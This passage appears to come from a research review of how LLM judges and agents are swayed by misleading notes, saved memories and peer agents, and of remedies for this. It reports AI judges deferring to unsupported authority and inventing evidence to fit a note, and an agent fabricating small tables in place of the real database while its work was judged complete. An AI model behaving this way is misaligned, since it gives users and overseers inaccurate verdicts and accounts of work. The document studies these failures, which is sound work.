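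*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools on 516 records of agents' work. Tools raised the F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 combines the share of passed work that was good with the share of good work that the judge passed. You and colleagues found that the gains are less consistent on benchmarks about which of two answers people prefer, perhaps because there is less to look up.

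The prompt may also contain someone else's opinion of the work, such as a reviewer's comment or a cheaper model's label, which can mislead text-only judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 check whether marketing messages followed the rules. In one set of 219 messages, it labelled 167 correctly when it saw no earlier label. When the prompt included a wrong label, presented as an earlier result, GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 17 of the 167. In another set, a simpler classifier had mislabelled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 25 when it did.

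GPT-4.1 had no way to detect that the labels in the first set were deliberately wrong, so giving them some weight wasn't unreasonable. Relying on a label is harder to justify when the judge has tools to check it. Labels can also influence a judge without stating a verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that GPT-4o favoured answers marked as an expert's.

### A note that contradicts the judge

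In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking protects a judge from a misleading note. They gave four models about 980 pieces of agents' work from five datasets. Three came from Shi and colleagues' benchmark and covered databases, files and web research. The other two were SWE-Bench-Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which they work from a command line.

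Each judge could inspect the finished work and decided whether the agent had completed the task. It first judged each piece three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. It then judged the same piece three more times with a short note about an earlier review that had reached the opposite verdict. The note cited an authority but contained no evidence.

Brown and colleagues compared the verdicts with the results of automatic checks, such as software tests, although Shi and colleagues say that human annotators supplied the labels for the web research. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was true only when the judge had been wrong.

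A harmful flip is a verdict that was correct without the note and becomes wrong with it. The harmful flip rate is

H = (correct verdicts that become wrong with the note) / (all verdicts that were correct without it)

Suppose a judge is right about 75 of 100 pieces of work without the note, but gets 15 of those 75 wrong with it. The harmful flip rate is 15/75, or 20%. If the note also leads the judge to correct 10 of its 25 original mistakes, it ends up right about 70 pieces, so its accuracy falls by only five percentage points.

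| Judge | Accuracy without note (%) | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1 |

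Brown and colleagues summarise the damage as up to 40% of correct verdicts, which is close to the overall rate for Opus 4.7. The rate for individual pairs of judge and dataset ranged from 3% to 77%, although the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts.

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and lost the most accuracy with it, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily a safer one. Sonnet 4.6 seems much more robust, but in SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 it was judging its own work and may have favoured it. On the other three datasets, its harmful flip rate was 21%, compared with 40% for Opus 4.7.

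The researchers suggest that judges resist the note better when they can verify the work more directly, for example by running tests. Their figures give this only weak support. GPT-OSS-120B flipped 36% of its correct verdicts on SWE-Bench-Verified, which has tests, but only 6% on the web research tasks. The database tasks had the highest average flip rate, even though a query can often show whether the work is correct.

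Some flips would also have happened without a note, because models don't give the same answer every time. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right on each run, the majority of three runs will be right about 65% of the time. A second set of three runs would overturn a correct majority about 35% of the time by chance. The experiment has no second set of runs without the note, so it can't show exactly how many flips were due to chance.

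A weaker version of the note gives a rough limit on how many of the flips chance could explain. In this version, someone who claimed no authority and admitted to having barely looked at the work made a hedged remark. The remark overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the full note. If each combination of judge and dataset counts equally, the figures are 11% and 31%. Even if chance caused all the flips after the hedged remark, it would explain less than a third of those after the full note by the first measure. But chance might well explain a good part of the flips that the hedged remark seemed to cause.

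### Why more investigation went with more flips

Brown and colleagues counted the turns that each judge took in the runs with the note. For the two Claude models, longer runs were more likely to end in a harmful flip (correlations of 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6), which suggests that these models weren't flipping simply because they accepted the note without checking. For the open-weight judges, longer runs were less likely to end in a harmful flip (−0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B).

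The researchers conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder won't help. This doesn't follow, because the judges chose how long to investigate. Difficult work takes more turns to judge and leaves the judge less certain, and so easier to sway. Temkit (2026), cited in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), found that earlier conversation shifted models' judgements most on items they were unsure about. Difficulty could therefore cause both the long runs and the flips, even if the extra turns did no harm.

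Disagreeing with the note can also lengthen a judge's run. In one example, a judge confirmed that a database migration was correct, then ran more queries to try to reconcile its findings with the note. The correlations also combine five datasets, which may differ in typical run length and flip rate. Only two had a limit on tool calls.

Testing whether investigation causes flips requires giving the same judge different limits on how much it can investigate the same work. Shi and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V3.2 without a note and found that its judgements improved as the limit rose, but nobody has shown that the note reverses this.

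### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three failure modes by comparing what the judge did with and without the note.

The first, which they call over-trust, is deferring after reaching the right conclusion. In the migration example, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in the database and that the other requirements were met. It still failed the work, and wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

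A judge can also invent evidence to support the note, which the researchers call hallucination. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly in the folder it had been asked to judge. It then decided that this folder was a backup and that the real one was unchanged.

In the third failure mode, under-investigation, the judge stops checking too early. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the problem and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that called the work complete, the judge saw the real tables listed but never looked inside them, and scored it 95.

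Three models (Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) classified the flips. Each read the judge's full transcripts with and without the note, along with the correct outcome, and chose one failure mode. The majority decided, and Opus 4.7 broke three-way ties.

The panel attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's to deference. The open-weight judges' harmful flips were split more evenly among the three causes. The Opus version is unclear because the methods section lists Opus 4.7, but the introduction and an appendix list Opus 4.6. The percentages come from a subset of the work and include ratings of qualities such as robustness, which have no automatic check. On whether the agent had completed the task, the panel attributed only 46% of the four judges' flips to deference and 33% to invention.

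Human annotators disagreed with that last result. Three people independently classified 97 harmful flips on the same question, and their majority labels were 73% deference, 18% stopping early and 9% invention. The panel matched these labels in 74% of cases, but always answering "deference" would have matched 73%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the panel scored 0.53 against the human majority, while pairs of people scored between 0.57 and 0.70 against each other. The panel labeled 26 flips as invention, compared with nine for the human majority. Deference therefore seems to be the main failure, but the shares for the other two are much less reliable.

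### Confirmation bias or deference to authority

The judge in the migration example gathered the right evidence, interpreted it correctly and then agreed with somebody who had given no evidence. Brown and colleagues call the whole effect confirmation bias, but sycophancy is a better word for this case.

Other flips look more like confirmation bias. The judge that ignored the real employee tables searched less thoroughly once it had been told the answer. In another case, an agent's answer about films named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without linking to it. The judge noticed the missing link with and without the note, but it accepted the footnote in all three runs without the note and treated the missing link as a reason to fail the work in all three runs with the note. This is similar to Darley and Gross's experiment with the videotaped school test.

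The researchers also count the footnote case as over-trust, and they don't report how many of the harmful flips in that category involved reinterpreted evidence. The 67% and 75% figures therefore mix sycophancy and confirmation bias in unknown proportions. Authority can't be the only cause, since Sonnet 4.6 also changed its answers in a separate task after claims with no named source.

Deferring to an expert can be sensible, and the ideal observer that Kumaran and colleagues used provides a standard for how much to defer. Without the note, the judge in the migration example was 99% confident that the work was correct. If a reviewer with 95% accuracy disagreed, the judge's confidence should have fallen to about 84%, and it should still have passed the work. Only a reviewer with more than 99% accuracy should have changed the verdict. The judge's 99% may itself have been too high, but it had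 counted the records, so an unsupported assertion shouldn't have outweighed what it found.

The note also corrected many wrong verdicts. Every judge switched to the note's verdict more often when the note was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that the judges still gave the evidence some weight. They may also have been less sure of their wrong verdicts. Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones for three of the judges because most of their initial verdicts were right.

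Real reviewers would be right more often than this note, which was true for only 24% to 30% of the work. The figures in the table imply that a reviewer's notes would improve Opus 4.7's accuracy if the reviewer were right more than about 66% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6's if the reviewer were right more than about 49% of the time. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's and that notes agreeing with the judge have no effect. A competent reviewer might easily exceed both thresholds, so hiding every earlier verdict from the judge could make it less accurate.

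The best corrections came from new evidence. One agent had claimed a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the page with the list was blocked. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was true, but with the note it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list. The panel attributed 33% of the helpful flips to better investigation like this, 38% to a new reading of the same evidence and 29% to deference that happened to be right. The safeguards that Brown and colleagues tested reduced helpful flips as well as harmful ones.

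## How an early mistake persists in long tasks, memory and groups of agents

An agent that makes a mistake early in a long task may base all its later work on it, whereas a misled judge gives one wrong verdict. The agent can also write the mistake into its notes or pass it to other agents. The damage depends largely on how likely each later step is to expose the mistake.

Suppose an agent starts with a false premise and takes 20 steps, each with an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The premise survives all 20 steps with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a slight bias in the agent's searches halves the chance of exposure at each step to 5%, the probability of survival rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An experimenter could easily miss a difference of five percentage points on a single step, but over 20 steps it roughly triples the share of false premises that reach the final answer.

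In practice, an agent's steps depend on each other, because its belief influences its next search and the results become part of the text it works from. Suppose the chance that a step exposes a false premise starts at 10% but shrinks by a tenth of its value after each step, as the agent collects more material that fits the premise. The premise then survives 20 steps about 40% of the time, and 36% of the time it is never exposed, however many steps the agent takes. Dependence between steps can also help the agent. If it builds a program on a wrong assumption, a crash may eventually reveal the mistake.

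### Wrong diagnoses in debugging

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. An agent gets a failure report, any logs that came with it, and the source code from before the fix, and has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure.

One of the bugs was in ZooKeeper, software that helps other programs coordinate across computers. The bug report emphasised the quorum, the group of servers that have to agree, so agents often searched only the folder of quorum code. The fault was outside that folder, so their keyword searches couldn't return the right file, and they reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis. As with the searches for Maren Corvane, the first guess determined which evidence the agent could find.

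The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of the faulty blocks on average, and Opus 5.5 found 71.8%. Among bugs without a usable crash record, Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the bug report named a faulty function and 65.6% when it named none of the faulty code. Bugs with fewer clues are harder to locate, so this gap doesn't prove that Astra held on to wrong guesses.

For more direct evidence, Jiang and colleagues examined 124 runs and counted one as a "late recovery" if the files in the final diagnosis were not among the first two source files the agent had opened. They found 26 late recoveries (21.0%), only nine of them among the 80 successful runs. They conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis.

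However, most agents that stayed with their early files were right to do so. Of the 98 runs that stayed, 71 succeeded, compared with nine of the 26 that moved on. Agents that opened the right file first had no mistake to recover from, so a better measure would be the share of bad starts that ended well. These figures give only a rough minimum for that share. If all 44 unsuccessful runs had started in the wrong files, nine of 53 bad starts would have ended well, or 17%. The share would be higher if some of the unsuccessful agents had opened the right file but blamed the wrong lines.

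The recovery figures are also weak evidence about the newest models, because 103 of the 124 runs used OpenCode, a coding-agent program that Jiang and colleagues paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini in their main tests.

A wrong diagnosis can also persist in other ways, as individual cases show. In a case from *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a coding agent edited a program, ran a test script and took some non-zero rows in the output as proof that the edit had worked. It submitted the fix without comparing the output to the program's output before the edit. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (2026) describes an agent that was told to read 200 lines on either side of an error but often looked only at a few lines around the one the software had reported. Some of its runs looped until a person stopped them.

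Agents can recover from mistakes much more often when the mistakes have visible consequences. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) covers ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, language models corrected 451 of the 593 wrong conclusions they had accepted about how a game worked, or 76%. People corrected 11 of 15. The model figure is probably too high for agents in general, because it leaves out unsuccessful runs, where uncorrected mistakes are likely to be more common. But it does show that models can abandon a theory after accepting it. A game responds to every move, so a wrong theory soon leads to a move that fails. An agent diagnosing a distributed system, however, often can't reproduce the failure and gets no sign that its diagnosis is wrong.

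A wrong diagnosis may also be worse than none if another agent acts on it. In a small pilot on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues gave a repair agent a good diagnosis, a poor one or none. The agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1% with none and 0% with a poor one. Six bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but we would expect this result if the agent searched where the diagnosis pointed.

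### Claims that agents save to memory

A new conversation normally clears an earlier mistake from the agent's context, but many personal agents keep notes about the user and read them in later conversations. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes carry a user's dubious claims forward. They ran 1,600 tasks with each of 16 models on two personal-agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

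In one task, a user says over several messages that discarding belongings is never right, and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving, which means cataloguing and keeping everything. The software then deletes the conversation, so only the agent's own notes carry over, and opens a new one in which the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients. In the example, the agent had noted the user's preference and wrote a guide telling the client to catalogue every item.

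Another model, Kimi K2.6, judged whether each of the three answers in the second conversation sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it beyond what the user had meant. A run fails a measure if any of its three answers fails it, and the failure rate is the average over these four measures.

| Runs compared | Failure when the agent didn't save the claim (%) | Failure when it did (%) |
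|---|---|---|
| All models | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| Newest models in four families | 16.8 | 40.8 |
| Their predecessors | 47.3 | 75.9 |
| Tasks with follow-up questions in a different domain | 17.8 | 43.4 |

The newest models failed much less often than their predecessors. On Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed 70.8% of the time and GPT-6 Sol failed 15.2%. A saved claim raised the failure rate by 24.0 percentage points in the newest models, slightly less than the 28.6 points in the older ones. Mao and colleagues stress that a saved claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6, but this ratio rose because failures without a saved claim fell even faster.

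The agents chose what to save, so the two columns may differ in other ways. A model that easily accepts dubious claims might save more of them and also give worse answers whether or not it saved them. Comparing runs of the same task reduced the gap only from 32.5 to 28.4 points, and comparing runs with the same model and program reduced it to 25.3.

The effect of correcting the agent after the first conversation is further evidence that the notes matter. With MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on questions in the same domain fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. About three quarters of the saved claims remained after two such requests, so the requests may have worked partly by adding qualifications to the notes.

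Saving a claim in a note can also make it look better supported than it was. In 38.8% of the runs that Mao and colleagues annotated, the note presented the claim as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure, with more authority than the user had given it. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user. An agent that later reads such a note can't tell whether the claim was a passing opinion or something the agent had checked, so it can't weigh the claim appropriately.

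Some of these failures may be reasonable behaviour. In a quarter of the tasks, the user presented the claim as a method for future work, so an agent that later applied it was doing what the user wanted. The tasks about social situations also used the top comment on an online advice forum as the right answer, which is not an objective standard. Reuse is much more clearly a failure when a personal preference appears in a guide for somebody else.

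*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes questions with clearer answers. In its simulated conversations, a user mentions a familiar but wrong belief, for example by saying they learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Later the user asks a neutral factual question about it. Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems, which store parts of past conversations and retrieve those that seem relevant. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the seven.

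| Model | Correct without memory (%) | Correct with a memory system (%) | Followed the wrong belief without memory (%) | Followed it with a memory system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1 | 26.0–36.0 | 27.4 | 44.5–64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3 | 56.3–63.4 | 18.7 | 32.0–42.7 |

Every memory system made both models less accurate. Accuracy also fell, to 30.6% and 61.7%, when the models got the full earlier conversation instead, so bad summaries can't be the whole explanation. But memory didn't cause all of the errors that matched the user's belief, since the models often gave the same wrong answer without memory, when they had never seen that belief.

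Better retrieval wouldn't solve the problem by itself. For three of the systems running on Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors across all the benchmark's tasks came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In one task, a user's preference changes and the agent must follow the new one. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B was right 53.1% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference, but 26.4% when it retrieved the old one as well. Adding a correction to an agent's memory may therefore do little while the original entry is still there.

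Xiang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reconsider with the question "Are you sure?". This made its answers worse on average, and they conclude that it reinforced the influence of memory. But the effect was especially large, with falls of 22 to 46 points, in the task where the model was right to use the memory, so the model was probably abandoning good answers under mild criticism, as the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment did.

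### Mistakes that spread between agents

A group of agents could in principle catch its members' mistakes. If five agents each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, even though their unanimous agreement will look like strong evidence.

An early simulation suggested that groups of agents would correct themselves. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 play ten people with different backgrounds and opinions. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about a claim and another read it and responded. A classifier scored the response from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, had well-established answers.

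The agents' opinions started evenly spread, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.49. When the claim was false, the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60, so most agents ended up rejecting it. When the claim was true, the average rose to 0.52. Groups moved towards the truth even when every agent started out wrong, but sometimes only part of the way. Ten agents who began by strongly denying that global warming is real still leaned towards denial at the end, with an average of −1.2.

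Opinions stayed divided only when Chuang and colleagues put confirmation bias into the prompt. The strong version told agents to believe only information that supported their views and to dismiss everything else. The final standard deviation of opinions was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. The figure for true claims was almost the same as at the start, so the agents had not moved further apart. This shows that GPT-3.5 could follow an instruction to dismiss opposing information, but not that it would do so by default.

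The simulation also doesn't show that discussion corrects mistakes, because agents that never interacted moved towards the accepted answer too when Chuang and colleagues asked for their opinions repeatedly. The model had learned in training that global warming is real, and this gradually outweighed the role it was playing. Its answers couldn't have moved towards a fact missing from its training in the same way, such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables.

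Later group experiments, which mostly test question answering rather than simulate public opinion, are less encouraging. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) summarises earlier work in which debate lowered accuracy because agents gave up correct answers under pressure from others, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo report in *Not Just RLHF* that groups of agents changed correct answers to wrong ones 44% to 98% of the time, depending on how the prompt presented the other agents' views and how strongly those agents agreed.

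*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studies how agreement with a user spreads through a group of models. A user endorses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six small open-weight models first judge separately whether the user is right. In each later round, every model sees the others' latest verdicts and can change its own. The models exchange only "correct" or "incorrect", so they can't persuade each other with arguments.

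Accuracy fell over the rounds. The smallest Llama model, with three billion parameters, seemed unusually influential. When other models changed their verdicts to match one a peer had just given, this model accounted for 23% to 27% of the recorded matches, compared with the 20% expected if all five peers had equal influence. This is only a correlation, because several peers could have given the same verdict and any of them might have caused the change.

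Kasprova and colleagues then told each model how sycophantic its peers had been in earlier tests. Accuracy now rose over the rounds, and the final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without this information. The models apparently gave less weight to peers that tended to agree with users. But the user was wrong in every question, so anything that made the models discount agreement with the user would have raised their accuracy. The same information might have led them to reject correct answers if the user had often been right.

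A group can also store its mistakes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) tests a system in which agents vote on what enters a shared knowledge base. Removing the system's defence against agents that side with a perceived authority lowered precision (the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance) from 0.826 to 0.744. Any agent that consults the knowledge base, even one that did not vote, can then retrieve the bad entries.

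### Consequences for systems in use

None of these experiments measured harm in deployed systems. The bugs in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark were real, but engineers had already fixed them. Mao and colleagues used real agent programs with scripted users, and Kasprova and colleagues had models answer exam questions. The experiments show that mistakes can persist in these ways, but not how often people at work rely on the mistaken results or notice the problem first.

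*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that extra turns and chances to reconsider raised truth-bias, the tendency to accept statements as true, by about 11 percentage points. The paper calls this a lower bound for deployed agents because they also have tools, plans and lasting memory, but that claim goes beyond its evidence. Memory might well make the effect larger, while a tool can make it smaller by letting the agent check a claim. An agent with a working test suite could easily do better than a model that only talks.

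The results still matter for estimating an agent's reliability. Developers often measure an agent on separate tasks and treat its errors as independent, but one saved claim can affect many tasks. Mao and colleagues found that a user's false claim, once saved in memory, raised the failure rate by 24 percentage points in the newest models they tested. At that rate, a claim that stayed in memory for 50 later conversations where it could matter would cause about 12 extra failures. The real number could be much higher or lower, because they tested only one later conversation per claim.

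GPT-5.5's results varied substantially between attempts 29% of the time on the 42 bugs whose reports had neither a usable crash record nor the name of any faulty code. This variation is a problem for anyone who runs the agent once, but it means a second attempt can reveal a doubtful diagnosis. The second attempt is much less informative if it starts from the first one's notes, because it may repeat the same mistake and appear to confirm it.

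## What produces these biases and what reduces them

Starting a second attempt without the notes from the first keeps mistakes from carrying over, but it can't remove a bias the model has in both attempts. Knowing where that bias comes from helps in dealing with it.

### Possible causes

One possible source of these biases is the text that models learn from. People write one-sided arguments and let a good impression of someone affect how they judge everything else about that person, so a model that learns to continue human text may pick up the same habits. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for four families of bias, including anchoring and a preference for the first option in a list, and found all four in every model. They argue that biases shared by models from three companies probably come from regularities in the training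 data. But the companies also use similar methods later in training, which could explain the shared biases too. The benchmark also doesn't test for confirmation bias.

Fine-tuning, the training that follows the initial stage called pretraining, may also contribute to these biases. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to this training. They also cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which training models to follow instructions amplified certain biases. But a reward for agreement can't explain why Kumaran and colleagues' models overreacted to objections far more than to agreement, or why Shapira and colleagues' models followed a credible source more readily than the user.

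Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what bias fine-tuning added, but not where the rest came from. A better test is to fine-tune copies of two pretrained models on each of two datasets. A bias that varies with the pretrained model but not the dataset more likely comes from pretraining, while one that varies with the dataset more likely comes from fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' models had all been through both stages, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

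The most direct evidence concerns a more immediate cause, the way earlier text affects what a model writes next. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, describe this as a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, θ) × P(θ | prompt)

Here θ is a hidden factor, such as whether the model treats a claim as true. Asking which health risks scientists have proven the flavouring MSG to cause gives more weight to the factors that go with "MSG is harmful", and the model answers accordingly. Kim and Torr don't claim to identify these factors, so the formula is an interpretation, but experiments do show that wording affects answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 64% of a set of questions about common misconceptions in their original wording, and 52% with one kind of slanted wording.

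Brown and colleagues studied what makes a misleading note influential. Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, marked which kinds of error a failed piece of work contained. A note asserting that an error was present had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. The effect also grew as the note's wording went from "might" to "definitely", and as its supposed source went from an earlier model to a domain expert. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Notes had about half as much effect in the middle of the transcript as in the system prompt.

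These experiments show that confident assertions in the prompt cause the shift, but they don't explain why such assertions influence models so much. Training on human text and preference training are both possible causes.

### Prompts that change how a model tests its guess

Jhaveri and colleagues took two remedies for the number task from research on people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a feature of the example and proposes a triple with the opposite feature. If the example is 12, −36, −36, the model might pick the equality of the last two numbers and try 2, 4, 6. A "yes" would mean that the equality probably doesn't matter. In Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, "DAX", which is the hidden rule, and "MED", which covers all other triples. A triple that would have got a "no" now gets "MED", so it is an example of one of the rules the model has to find.

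Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Averaging their individual results gives those figures only for the six settings with thinking mode, with both prompts combined.

| Settings | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Some models that ran without thinking did much worse with Dual-Goal. Qwen3-32B's success rate, for example, fell from 33% to 10%. Dual-Goal more than halved its correct first guesses, so much of the drop came before it had tested anything. The model then found no rules by testing. Keeping track of two rules may have been too much for a model that wrote about 15 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn.

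These results also suggest that the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is an unreliable way to judge a remedy. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.57 under Dual-Goal, but all its correct answers were first guesses, so it found no rules by testing. Under Think-in-Opposites, GPT-4o's ratio fell while its success rate rose from 11% to 16%.

I think the prompts helped thinking models at least partly by bringing new rules to mind. When Jhaveri and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a list of candidate rules, Think-in-Opposites more than doubled the model's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-32B's ratio also doubled, and its success rate rose by only two percentage points. Better testing may still matter, because Qwen3-8B gained nine points and these games allowed only four tests. With Dual-Goal, the thinking models' average success rate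 rose from 14% to 72% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 65% to 57% on rules about properties such as being prime. The rules about signs made up only 15 of the 80 games but accounted for most of the net gain. Dual-Goal is about a rule and its opposite, which may have made models think of positive and negative numbers.

In the blicket games, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of thinking models by nine points on average and made almost no difference without thinking.

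### Training the habit into a model

A user has to remember to add a prompt, and its wording has to suit the task. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to build the behaviour into the model. They had a teacher model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then fine-tuned a student model to produce the same tests when given only the ordinary prompt. The rules in these games differed from those in the final test.

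When Qwen3-32B learned from its own games, its success rate rose from 41% to 64%, about the same as with the prompt itself. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 21% to 35% when it learned from its own games, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. It rose to 59% when Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B's games instead, and to 44% when Qwen3-32B had played those games with the ordinary prompt, so much of the benefit came from having a stronger teacher.

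The training carried over to other tasks less evenly. In the blicket games, the self-taught Qwen3-32B went from 57% to 77%, below the 86% it reached with a prompt written for that task. The self-taught Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance. In mathematics, the models got up to five more attempts at any problem they had answered wrongly. Qwen3-8B's final score rose from 33% to 60% on one set of competition problems and from 30% to 40% on another. Qwen3-32B's gains were too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because it already solved most of the problems in the first set.

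Jhaveri and colleagues see this as a general habit of questioning one's own hypothesis. They may be right, but it is odd that the smaller model then used the habit in mathematics and hardly at all in the blicket games, which are much closer to its training. Also, in the mathematics test, models were told they were wrong only when they were. A model that had become more willing to abandon any answer would do well on this test but badly when a critic was mistaken.

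### Telling a search agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu added one sentence to the agent's instructions in runs where the user gave a wrong guess. The sentence was an instruction either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points from runs with the same wrong guess but no added sentence. "Opened" means the agent opened at least one of the first-hand records naming the right candidate.

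| Model | Search against the hypothesis: opened | Search against the hypothesis: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

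Searching against the hypothesis worked well for Luna and Sol, which had lost accuracy because they seldom retrieved the counter-evidence. Sol regained nearly all of the 42 points it had lost because of the wrong guess. Reading both sides helped them about half as much, probably because an agent whose results all name Maren Corvane hasn't seen a second candidate to read about.

Telling Qwen3-Next to read both sides barely helped, although the instruction seemed to suit an agent that tended to retrieve the right records and leave them unopened. With that instruction, it retrieved those records eight points less often. Telling it to search against its hypothesis worked much better. Knowing where an agent fails therefore narrows down the remedies worth trying, but doesn't show which one will work. Xiao and Yu treat the matching of remedies to failures as a hypothesis and call these tests exploratory.

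The results for GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 show most clearly why experiments should measure the final answer as well as which documents a model opens. Both models had made most of their errors after opening the right record. When they searched against the hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened the right record no more often than before. MiniMax became less accurate despite opening the right record slightly more often.

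Nobody knows why MiniMax got worse. It may be because the instruction also applies when the agent's hypothesis is correct. If MiniMax had read the first-hand records and was leaning towards Dagny Vantiel, the instruction would have made it look for evidence against her. It could then have found the three records that name Corvane, and reading more records doesn't necessarily help an agent that weighs them badly.

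GLM-5's gain is also strange because it is larger than the 21-point drop caused by the wrong guess. Even without a guess, GLM-5 had not chosen an answer in about a fifth of trials, so the instruction may have made it choose an answer more often. Testing the same instruction without a guess would help separate this effect from a reduction in bias.

These runs also leave out users who guess correctly. A correct guess had raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, and an instruction that makes Luna less likely to accept wrong guesses might also make it less likely to accept correct ones. In the worst case, the instruction would cancel all of that gain and lower Luna's overall accuracy once about half of users' guesses were correct. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a search for reasons against a correct answer should mostly fail, but it needs to be measured.

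### Warning a judge about earlier verdicts

Brown and colleagues tested four ways to protect a judge from a note that contradicts it:

- A one-line warning that any earlier review may be unreliable, and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- A checklist on which the judge works out the requirements and cites something it observed for each one.
- A short set of written advice on judging, which the researchers drew from the judge's past runs.
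- A second pass, without tools, that overturns a "fail" verdict unless the verdict cites a specific failure.

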